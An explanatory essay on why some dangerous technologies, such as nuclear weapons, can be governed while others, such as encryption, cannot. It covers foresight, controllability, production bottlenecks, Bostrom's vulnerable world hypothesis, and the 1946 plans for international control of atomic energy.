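# How Foresight and Controllability Shape Which Dangerous Technologies Can Be Governed

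## What does it mean to say that a dangerous technology can be governed?

Technology governance means steering how people make, spread and use a technology. It includes treaties, laws, inspections, export licences and professional codes, and involves scientists and companies as well as governments. The results vary widely for dangerous technologies.

Nuclear weapons and encryption show how much control over dangerous technologies can vary. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspectors keep count of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Strong encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. Governments restricted its export because of its military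 value, and Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) still use cryptography as a main example in their account of controls on information technology. But encryption spread despite the restrictions, and most people with a phone now use it every day.

Control more or less held for the bomb and failed for encryption. One explanation is that making a bomb takes scarce material and a large plant, while making encryption takes mathematics and a computer. Another is timing. If people recognise a danger early, they can act before entrenchment, the process by which investment, habits and interests build up around a technology and make it hard to change. Both explanations are plausible and easy to support with well-chosen anecdotes, so the terms need careful definition first.

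### Governed how far, and to what end?

A technology counts as governed when its harmful production or use stays well below what it would otherwise be, even if the technology is not abolished. Nine states have nuclear weapons, for example, but the number could easily be higher.

So governing comes in degrees, and the degree can change from year to year and from country to country. The worldwide system of nuclear inspection still exists, for example, but it has a large gap in Iran. The IAEA aims to detect within one month if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. At the end of July 2025, it reminded Iran that the agency's check on the country's declared stock was already overdue (IAEA, 2026). In November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, according to *West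 presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

The definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe "what it would otherwise be". Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they gave up. We can only estimate how many of these would have gone ahead without treaties and inspections, so claims that a technology "is governed" are uncertain too.

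What counts as governing a technology also depends on the aim. The most ambitious aim is to prevent invention. The physicist Edward Teller planned ten-gigaton bombs, each about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but according to Maas they were never built. A second aim is to limit who has a technology once it exists, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. A third is to limit use without restricting possession. Criminal law treats hacking this way, since the tools are widely available but breaking into someone's computer is an offence. Finally, governments can try to limit the damage, for instance by stocking vaccines against a pathogen that an attacker might release.

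One of these aims can substitute for another. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) explains that states limit access to nuclear weapons because defending against them is difficult and deterring their use by threatening retaliation risks escalation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) instead lists access to the underlying technology, development, production and use as points where regulation can act. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, add safe and secure handling, which would cover an accident in a laboratory that was not trying to make a weapon. Whether a technology counts as governable can depend on which aim is chosen. Export controls on encryption failed to limit who had it, but that failure alone is little evidence about whether the police can catch people who use it for crime.

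### The vocabulary of control

Most attempts to limit who has a technology rely on supply-side control, which restricts access to materials, equipment or knowledge. Harris's *Concluding Observations* gives the example of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. Demand-side policy tries to reduce the desire for a weapon. A country that trusts an ally to defend it has less reason to build a bomb, and Harris and colleagues credit deterrence and defence with persuading at least some countries that they could do without one.

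Supply-side control works best where there is a control point, a step in production that few actors can perform or supply. Watching or restricting that step restricts production as a whole. Uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that a bomb needs, is the standard example. Around the end of 2015, Harris estimated that fewer than ten countries supplied reactors or the technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium.

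Besides enrichment plants, producing a weapon requires materials, other equipment and plant, energy, money and skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list for nuclear weapons, which includes uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, specialists in electronics, and institutions able to run a huge construction project. Some of the skill required is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and working with others because written instructions do not convey it. The physicists of the Manhattan Project badly underestimated how much of it they would need. As the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in The Independent, Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner advised him against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up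 needing several thousand staff. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

Controls get harder to design when a technology is dual-use, here meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful applications. For example, British scientists and officials turned the insecticide Amiton into a nerve agent. Definitions of dual-use differ in scope. The European Commission's covers goods with both civil and military uses, while a group at the University of Maryland extends its oversight proposals to well-meant research that could do harm by accident, which takes in far more laboratories.

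Finally, an agreement to hold back is worth more if the parties can check on each other. This is called verification, and it can rely on inspectors or intelligence. START I, the nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, used both. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes routine and short-notice inspections as well as satellites, and says each side agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

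### Foresight and controllability

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues that managing a risk takes two kinds of condition. Knowledge conditions concern what the risk is, which activities affect it, and through what causal mechanism. Control conditions concern the capacity to do something about it. He thinks the two often conflict over a technology's life, a problem best known as the Collingridge dilemma.

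Foresight and controllability are narrower versions of Parson's two conditions. Foresight means recognising a specific danger, and how it would arise, before the technology is in wide use. Later knowledge can still be very useful, but it doesn't count as foresight. Controllability means how far a technology's own properties allow outsiders to detect, limit or stop its making and use. Parson's "control" also includes legal authority, administrative capacity and the ability to build political support. These matter too, but including them in the definition would hide the difference between how easy a technology is to control and whether a government wants to control it.

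Put together, the conditions make a grid. The examples are provisional.

| | Outsiders can readily detect or limit production | Outsiders can do little to detect or limit production |
|---|---|---|
| **People saw the danger before wide use** | Nuclear weapons | Strong encryption |
| **People saw the danger only after wide use** | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | Cyber weapons |

Harris explains the cells for nuclear and information technology. The destructive power of nuclear technology was clear from the outset, and the key materials, suppliers and activities are few. With information technology, people recognised the destructive potential only after civilian uses were well established, and most cyber weapons need no special materials or facilities. CFCs, once common as refrigerants and spray propellants, came from a fairly small number of chemical manufacturers. But the chemists Mario Molina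 and Sherwood Rowland discovered only in the 1970s that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. Encryption is the most debatable entry because it also protects people, for example by securing their bank accounts. Officials saw early that it would stop them reading other people's messages, which is a danger from their point of view.

Comparing nuclear and cyber weapons cannot show whether foresight or controllability matters more, because nuclear weapons meet both conditions and cyber weapons meet neither. They also differ in the kind of harm they threaten. Harris observes that the risks that have moved governments most are risks to human life, which cyber weapons threaten only indirectly. CFCs and encryption are more informative because each meets one condition without the other. Countries brought CFCs under control even though the danger was discovered late, while encryption spread despite early warning.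 Controllability therefore seems the more important condition, though two cases are thin evidence. Sorting technologies by whether they meet each condition also hides many intermediate cases. Harris puts biological technology between nuclear and information technology, with more materials and users than the first and fewer than the second.

### Calling a technology controllable because someone controlled it

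One has to rate a technology's properties before looking at the outcome, or the argument can easily become circular. If we call nuclear weapons controllable because they stayed rare, we can't then say that they stayed rare because they are controllable. No evidence could count against that explanation.

In *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), Jonathan Tucker and his co-authors scored the "governability" of emerging biological and chemical technologies as high, medium or low on five criteria: how mature the technology is, how many scientific disciplines it combines, whether it consists more of hardware or of information, how fast it is advancing, and how far it has spread internationally. Of 14 technologies, only miniature devices for making chemicals scored high on both governability and risk of misuse. Michael Moodie, who reviewed the book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing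 the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, accepts that such scores have to be subjective but asks whether another group of equally good experts would have given the same ones.

A technology may also have spread to few countries *because* export controls worked, in which case using the fifth count to score it as governable makes the argument circular again. Harris's figure of fewer than ten supplier countries has the same problem, since it partly reflects decades of effort to keep the number down. A better measure would be one an engineer could have assessed before anyone attempted control, such as how much industrial plant and electricity it took to enrich uranium in 1945.

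Claims about foresight can be circular too, because people look back, remember the warnings that came true, and call those foresight. Before new particle colliders opened on Long Island and near Geneva, a few experts thought the collisions might conceivably destroy the Earth, but people seldom count that warning. A fair test of foresight has to include the warnings that didn't come true.

### Which cases reach the sample

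The other trap is that the cases available to study may be a biased sample. In the extreme case, no historian could record a technology that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate catastrophes that would leave no observers. They were writing about asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the same reasoning applies to technologies, so the absence of such a catastrophe so far may show only that we were lucky.

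Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is a mistake. Suppose that each generation faces an unknown chance *P* of a huge eruption, and that life survives any one eruption with known probability *q*. After *n* generations, a survivor finds that eruptions came before a fraction *f* of them, so there were *fn* eruptions in all. The chance that life survived them all is *q*^(*fn*), or about 35 per cent for ten eruptions with *q* = 0.9. This chance does not depend on *P*, so once the survivor has counted the eruptions, having survived them adds no information about how often they happen, and *f* remains a good estimate of *P* if *n* is large.

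Two effects cancel out. Among worlds that have survived this long, the true rate of eruptions tends to be higher than the record suggests, but surviving this long is itself evidence that the rate is low. An opponent would object to treating one's own existence as ordinary evidence, the way an outside observer on Mars could treat it. Thomas's case for doing so seems strong.

Another problem is that the sample is often small. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of eighty years without use would still have been 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent, so we cannot tell from the record whether the risk was managed well or we were moderately lucky. Parson makes the same point about rare disasters in general, arguing that a low death toll does not prove that anyone managed the risk well.

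Weapons that few states wanted distort the sample in a different way. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that restraint over chemical and biological weapons came more easily because they are unreliable, difficult to control and often less effective than conventional arms. If so, bans on them are weaker evidence that bans work than they seem. Technologies that nobody tried to limit can also distort the sample. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), which studies how the overlap between military and civilian uses affects arms control, excludes bayonets from its 24 technologies because they had so little effect on modern military power that states had no reason to bargain over them. It also excludes semiconductors and combustion engines. The absence of treaties limiting them would have seemed to support its theory strongly, but states had little to gain from such limits.

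Maas's Verfassungsblog essay describes a bias in the opposite direction. People remember the failures of arms control but barely mention the weapons that nobody built, which later readers assume could never have worked. He has a point, and his long list of abandoned projects helps correct the idea that whatever can be built will be. But an abandoned project was not necessarily governed. The list also includes French hovertrains, which were abandoned because of conflicts of interest among the state elite, and nuclear-powered aircraft, where cost mattered as well as risk.

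The most useful cases are those where some people badly wanted the weapon and others seriously tried to restrain it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* mentions several from the start of the twentieth century, when states genuinely wanted mutual limits on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas but could not make them work in wartime. Poison gas is harder to interpret because armies used it heavily in the First World War but mostly kept it in storage in the Second. Before crediting the rules, one has to ask whether generals in each period still wanted to use it.

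## How do production requirements make control possible?

Production requirements can make a weapon controllable even when generals badly want it. A government that needs a scarce material, a large plant or a great deal of electricity gives others a chance to interfere as it acquires them. When a weapon is hard to produce, fewer actors can make it, outsiders can see signs of the work, suppliers can refuse to sell, inspectors can count material, and everyone else has longer to respond.

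### Five channels and how they fail

Cost alone excludes most people. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, according to *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023), and hardly anyone but a state can spend that. The skill required excludes even some groups with money and trained staff. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was rich and recruited biologists and chemists from universities, but it acquired a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax by mistake and never managed to produce botulinum toxin, according to *Double-Edged Innovations* (Tucker 2010). More actors become capable when someone finds a cheaper process or a substitute for the scarce input. For this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers. Any method that uses less energy or a smaller plant makes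 a bomb feasible for more actors, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for it.

Large plants are also hard to hide, because they need power lines, deliveries and staff. Instruments can detect fissile material at a distance by the radiation it emits, although Tucker notes that nobody can detect bacteria or viruses remotely. Detection fails when plants become small enough. Chemical microreactors run reactions in tiny channels instead of large vats, and Robert Hunt Sprinkle (2013), reviewing *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, notes that a set of them could make useful quantities of a weapons chemical in a very small space. Remote sensors would not identify the site as a chemical plant, let alone a weapons plant.

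A buyer who can't make an input has to get it from a seller, who learns of the request and can refuse it. But one willing seller can defeat everyone else's refusal. Michael Tu, in a historical chapter of Tucker's volume, concludes that denying people a technology can work early on, when there are few suppliers, but becomes less effective as the technology spreads. Funding is also an input, and new funders can appear quickly. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes how private funders and individual states paid for stem cell work instead. Substitutes also weaken controls. Illegal drug makers responded to controls with new production methods and with designer drugs that the law didn't yet cover. Sometimes refusal works better outside production. A 2006 US law left online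 gambling legal but stopped banks and card companies from processing the payments. According to Sandberg, this prevented a market aimed at Americans from growing, although some gamblers got around it.

Counting works for materials that stay where they are put and don't multiply. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium suit it because people have to manufacture them, at great expense, and they have few civilian uses. If 100 kilograms enter a plant and 92 come out, someone has to explain the other eight. But a laboratory that gives away a sample of bacteria can grow it back within days, so its records would show nothing missing. Locking up samples also helps less than it used to, since biologists can now build some viruses from synthetic DNA. Even with uranium, counting misses whatever a country made before inspectors arrived and never declared. An undeclared stockpile defeats several controls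 at once, because its owner no longer needs the plant, the supplier or the years of work.

Those years matter because other governments can use them to negotiate, impose sanctions, prepare defences or bomb the site. Some delay is likely even for technologies that will eventually be easy. Bostrom imagines a dangerous biological technique that, for its first several years, only experts in a particular kind of laboratory can use. Employers could screen those experts closely while governments prepared more lasting controls. But a civilian plant that is already running can greatly shorten the delay, and governments may waste the time they get. International agreements can take decades to negotiate, as Bostrom says, and a country that has agreed may change its mind before the last one joins.

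### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Why does it matter so much how many actors are capable? Suppose that each of *N* actors has the same chance *p* of misusing a technology in any one year, independently of the others. One actor gets through a year without misuse with probability 1 − *p*. All of them get through *T* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*NT*), so the chance of at least one misuse is

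1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*).

If *p* is 0.0001 (one in ten thousand), the chance of at least one misuse over 50 years is about 4.4 per cent with nine actors and 99.3 per cent with 1,000. Misuse becomes more likely than not after about 770 years with nine actors and after about seven years with 1,000.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) presents a related model of a world where biotechnology lets thousands or millions of people end civilisation. In the model, human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology and society. If half of all civilisations die in each such period, only about one in 10^24 is left after 80 periods. Sotos suggests this could explain why we have seen no aliens.

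Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and the figure for 1,000 actors is sensitive to that uncertainty. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.0002 or zero. The average is still 0.0001, but the chance of misuse by 1,000 actors over 50 years falls from 99.3 to 50 per cent, because if *p* is zero, it is zero for all of them. For nine actors, the chance falls only from 4.4 to 4.3 per cent. Anyone alarmed by the 99.3 per cent figure therefore has to be confident that people with the means have some appreciable tendency to use them.

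Actors may also not be independent, because the same crisis could set them all off. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 misuse the technology in a given year or none do. The chance of at least one misuse over 50 years is then only 0.5 per cent, the same as for a single actor, but any misuse would be 1,000 misuses at once. The expected number of misuses is still five, as it is when actors are independent. Actors can also influence one another. Bostrom thinks a first attack would give other people the idea, which would raise *p* for everyone after it. Deterrence should lower *p*, at least for states that have something to lose.

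If actors aren't equally dangerous, each needs its own *p*, and the chance that nobody misuses the technology is the product of each actor's chance of not misusing it. Suppose that nine states have the technology and 991 university laboratories then acquire it, each a hundred times less likely than a state to misuse it. The 50-year risk rises from 4.4 to only 9 per cent. If instead 999 actors are harmless and one has a 10 per cent chance of misuse each year, the 50-year risk is 99.5 per cent. That is almost the same as for 1,000 equally dangerous actors, but a government able to identify the one dangerous actor could remove all of the risk.

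Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of dangerous people would help much in general. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we don't know how destructive a new technology would be. An individual might be able to kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers offsets only a doubling of destructiveness, which is about 0.3 of a tenfold step (the base-10 logarithm of 2). Spread over four steps, from a million deaths to ten billion, that averts disaster in about 7.5 per cent of cases.

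It isn't always clear what counts as one actor, either. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that American leaders delegated nuclear launch authority several ranks down for much of the Cold War. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. An actor also needn't be malicious to do harm. If many well-meaning scientists each decide alone whether to publish something dangerous, the decision effectively falls to whoever most underestimates the danger. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

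### Was humanity lucky that bombs are hard to make?

In Bostrom's best-known example, "easy nukes", nuclear weapons have almost no production requirements. The example starts from a real event on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

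Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, universities would have had to close their physics departments without a public explanation, and the unemployed physicists would have tried to guess the secret. Some would have guessed correctly, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, using informants, house raids and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

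The example illustrates Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing illegal things, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few apocalyptic ones. Devastation means at least 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

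The more harm a weapon can do in a single use, the harder it needs to be to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But Bostrom expects civilisation would be gone within a few years if the same group could spend that year producing a pathogen that killed billions from a single release.

The difficulty of producing a technology does little about the other vulnerabilities on his list. A few powerful states might have strong reasons to strike first, millions of people might each do slight damage, as with greenhouse gases, or an experiment might go wrong in a way nobody foresaw. Cold War arsenals peaked at about 70,000 nuclear warheads even though very few countries could build them.

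The production requirements that make control possible may not last. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom proposed the "technological completion conjecture": unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that general progress makes neglected routes easier, until even a tiny effort succeeds. He allows that the conjecture could be false, because some possible technologies may be too difficult to reach even with unlimited time, or because people may never develop something they could have. People may also obtain a capability without using it.

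Sandberg supports the idea with examples such as Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, conceived in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991. He notes that the conjecture can't cover every machine, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts while resources are finite. He thinks this matters little, because he is concerned with whether those who want an important capability, possibly just a small group, can get it.

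The conjecture is hard to test because any capability that people still lack can count as one they will obtain later, and a list of old ideas that came true leaves out the ones that didn't. The Babbage case also offers some encouragement. Sandberg notes that workshops of Babbage's own day could probably have made the parts, so more than 150 years passed for reasons other than technical difficulty. For anyone trying to govern a technology, a delay that long is nearly as good as a ban. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that people will find an easy route to mass destruction if one exists, and it gives no reason to think one does.

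Bostrom and Sandberg both conclude that humanity was lucky in what nuclear weapons require. Nielsen's figures lend this some support, because they show how narrow the barrier is. A one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, and that much electricity would cost around $50,000 wholesale. The modern American B83 bomb costs even less for its yield, about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. So energy isn't what keeps bombs out of private hands. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would be simple for someone who already had the plutonium. The barrier is almost entirely the fissile material, which is why American planners in 1946 built their scheme for international control around uranium.

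Sandberg mentions a natural reactor in Gabon, where a chain reaction started by itself in uranium ore about two billion years ago. At that time, natural uranium contained several times as much of the fissile isotope as it does now, so a civilisation that arose back then would have found much of the enrichment already done.

Nielsen argues that the lack of accidental nuclear explosions in the past doesn't rule out easy ones, because natural processes arrange matter at random and have produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements, while a scientist who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous ones. To show that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, but the first chemist to make some oxygen and a strong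 spark could set the whole surface alight, since burning magnesium can take its oxygen from carbon dioxide.

Physicists have now searched deliberately for about ninety years, with enormous military budgets, and no easy route to a bomb has become public, which is decent evidence that none exists. Szilard was lucky in that he couldn't have known this in 1933. The next invention doesn't necessarily carry the same odds, because whether a dangerous pathogen is easy to make has nothing to do with the isotopes of uranium. The economist Robin Hanson, in his reply *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical of the broader claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking and so on. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of them.

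### Rating a technology in advance

Tucker's five criteria of governability are an attempt to judge in advance how controllable a technology will be. Assessors rate the technology on each criterion and average the ratings. A high average means that binding law could work, a medium one leaves voluntary guidelines and self-regulation, and a low one leaves only measures such as professional codes and education.

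| Factor | Easier to govern when | Connection with production |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | It consists of hardware, not information | Direct: hardware needs materials and makers |
| Maturity | It is at the prototype or early commercial stage | Partial: few firms make it yet |
| Convergence | It draws on a single discipline | Slight: mainly about how many professions must cooperate |
| Rate of advance | It improves slowly | Indirect: fast progress can shrink plants and costs |
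| International diffusion | Few countries have it | Partial: counts possible suppliers, but controls affect the number |

Embodiment is the factor most clearly about production, but it is hard to apply to biology. Sprinkle reports that Alexander Kelle, who wrote the chapter on synthetic biology, objected that DNA is both a physical substance and a code for information. Hardware can also be hard to govern. A limited number of manufacturers make machines for stimulating the brain with magnetic fields, and they could track sales, but Tucker's volume rates the machines' governability as fairly low because nobody can easily check what a foreign customer does with one.

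The five factors in Tucker's governability score don't include the cost and skill needed to use a technology. He counts these in a separate rating of the risk of misuse, under "accessibility" and "ease of misuse". The governability score therefore leaves out much of what keeps nuclear weapons rare. Averaging the factors is also a problem, because a single control point can outweigh everything else. Tucker recognises this in the case of synthetic biology. It combines many disciplines, which should make it hard to govern, but it depends on automated DNA synthesis, where regulators can intervene.

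Microreactors show that it also matters which technology one rates. They score well because they are hardware and few companies make them. But they also let people produce chemicals in small, hidden plants, which makes chemical weapons *less* governable. A government that looked only at the score for microreactors might overlook how they weaken older controls on chemical weapons.

### What control costs when production is easy

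When a technology is hard to produce, regulators can control its production without most people noticing. Inspectors monitor nuclear reactors and enrichment plants, for example, but nobody has to monitor the people who use the electricity. Sandberg, reviewing many historical bans, finds that they can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail for what he calls "lightweight" technologies, which people can develop in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that the most dangerous new technologies would be of this kind. AI chips fall awkwardly between these cases, since few companies make the best ones but many people have legitimate uses for them.

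Anyone could produce a lightweight technology, so controlling it means watching everyone. That is about eight billion people, compared with the roughly 1,300 sites the IAEA visits. Bostrom argues that restricting the ingredients is hopeless if they are everywhere, that secrecy fails because other people will make the same discovery, and that threats of punishment fail against people who don't mind dying. He concludes that the only option left is to catch attackers while they are still preparing, which would require a state to see what each of its citizens is doing.

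Bostrom's illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers. Software flags suspicious activity for human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks states would also need global governance strong enough to make every country take part, because a pandemic could start in a single country without such a system.

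He argues that waiting for proof of danger could be fatal. A system like this would take years to build, but the warning might come only days before the first attack, for instance when a blogger explains how to misuse a newly published result. One option is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off.

Wrongly flagging innocent people would be a bigger problem than the expense. Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million might belong to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If the software caught nearly all of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, it would still flag about eight million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every real attacker. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

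The more serious objection is that such power is itself a grave danger. Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He calls a system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. In the formula, surveillance lowers *p* for billions of ordinary people but adds a small group of very powerful actors, who run the system and would be very hard to remove because they could see every plot against them. If their chance of seizing permanent control were 1 per cent a year, it would reach about 40 per cent over 50 years.

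Bostrom replies that engineers might design the surveillance system so that several independent bodies had to consent before anyone could use it, and that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a panic. Nielsen hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", because he wants any answer to preserve most of what is good about liberal institutions. Neither has shown that such safeguards would hold against a government determined to remove them, and Bostrom does not say whether the surveillance would be worth it overall.

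His argument is strong if a technology as bad as easy nukes is coming, but much weaker otherwise. Hanson cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" and fears that reasoning from very unlikely extremes will produce bad policy. Giving up privacy everywhere, perhaps permanently, is a very large sacrifice for protection against a weapon that may not be possible.

Governments have cheaper ways to control technologies that still need special equipment. Bostrom suggests that they could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. That would create a control point where production doesn't naturally have one, and governments would monitor those companies and their customers. It would work only if countries acted together, because a customer turned away in one country could look for a supplier in another with laxer rules.

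## Did the difficulty of making fissile material keep nuclear weapons rare?

Giving a dangerous step in production to a few closely watched suppliers, as Bostrom suggests for DNA, is an old idea. In 1946, American officials considered a more drastic version for uranium. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how countries could use atomic energy without using it against each other. Their report, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), proposed that an international body control every useful deposit of uranium.

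### A problem with boundaries

The consultants thought this could work because the problem "has definable boundaries". They wrote that protecting against the misuse of atomic energy would be vastly more difficult if people could soon expect to get it from clay, iron or some other common material. Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, published 73 years later, explores that scenario.

The consultants' confidence came from physics. Only the very lightest and very heaviest nuclei release energy on a large scale. Joining light nuclei takes conditions like those inside the sun, which nobody could reproduce in 1946. Among the heavy elements, uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can't start one, but a country with a fair amount of uranium can use thorium to make more explosive material, so the consultants wanted to control both. Rich deposits of either occur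 only in special geological conditions, which limited the area that anyone would have to watch.

The consultants asked only that their scheme make sense for "the next decade or two", and they expected that adding new materials later would be easier than setting up the system. Nuclear weapons have depended on fissile material for much longer than that. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Such a bomb joins light nuclei, but it needs an ordinary fission bomb to set it off, so its makers still need fissile material.

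The plan divided nuclear activities by whether they could be a step towards a bomb. Mining uranium and thorium, making plutonium in large reactors and enriching uranium counted as dangerous, and only a new Atomic Development Authority could do them. Countries could get licences for the rest. They could run small research reactors, produce radioactive isotopes for industry and eventually build power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it hard to use in a weapon.

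Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. In April 1946 the State Department released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, who warned that denaturing alone could not provide safety (State Department, 1946). A country would probably need one to three years to produce a significant number of bombs if it first had to build a plant to reverse the denaturing, but perhaps only months if it had a plant ready. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in their history of these negotiations, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that denaturing of this kind isn't technically possible.

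The consultants also doubted that inspection would work on its own. If every country may run its own reactors, inspectors have to work out whether a legal plant is serving an illegal purpose, and rivalry gives each government a reason to cheat. Inspection is easier when only the Authority may run reactors, because any other reactor is a violation whatever its purpose. The consultants added that good scientists would not want to join a body that only policed other people's work, and that such a body would soon know too little to recognise a new route to the bomb.

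The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants guessed that enrichment would always need plants like these, but cautioned that this was "not a law of nature". Yet they relied on it elsewhere, arguing that nobody could hide a programme running all the way from mine to bomb because the total effort would be so vast. That argument would become much weaker if enrichment plants shrank.

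### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations, and Baruch changed it before doing so in June 1946. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters and to punish violators swiftly, possibly with atomic weapons. He also left mining and refining to private companies. His version began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

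Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the Americans didn't know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to go ahead. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch's plan within days with one that put the risk on the United States instead. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, the Security Council veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. In December ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

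Uranium was still indispensable and the danger was obvious after Hiroshima, so controllability and foresight were both largely present in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure of international control was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought that their monopoly gave them leverage and would last for years. Better diplomacy could not have fixed the problem with monitoring either. Any monitoring open enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed the locations of Soviet facilities, which some American generals favoured bombing.

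Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer thinking or better-informed officials would have saved the plan. They think it could have succeeded only in radically different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with a junior role or two superpowers with roughly equal arsenals. They acknowledge that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Still, the case is a strong counterexample to the idea that governments will control a technology once control is technically feasible and the danger is clear.

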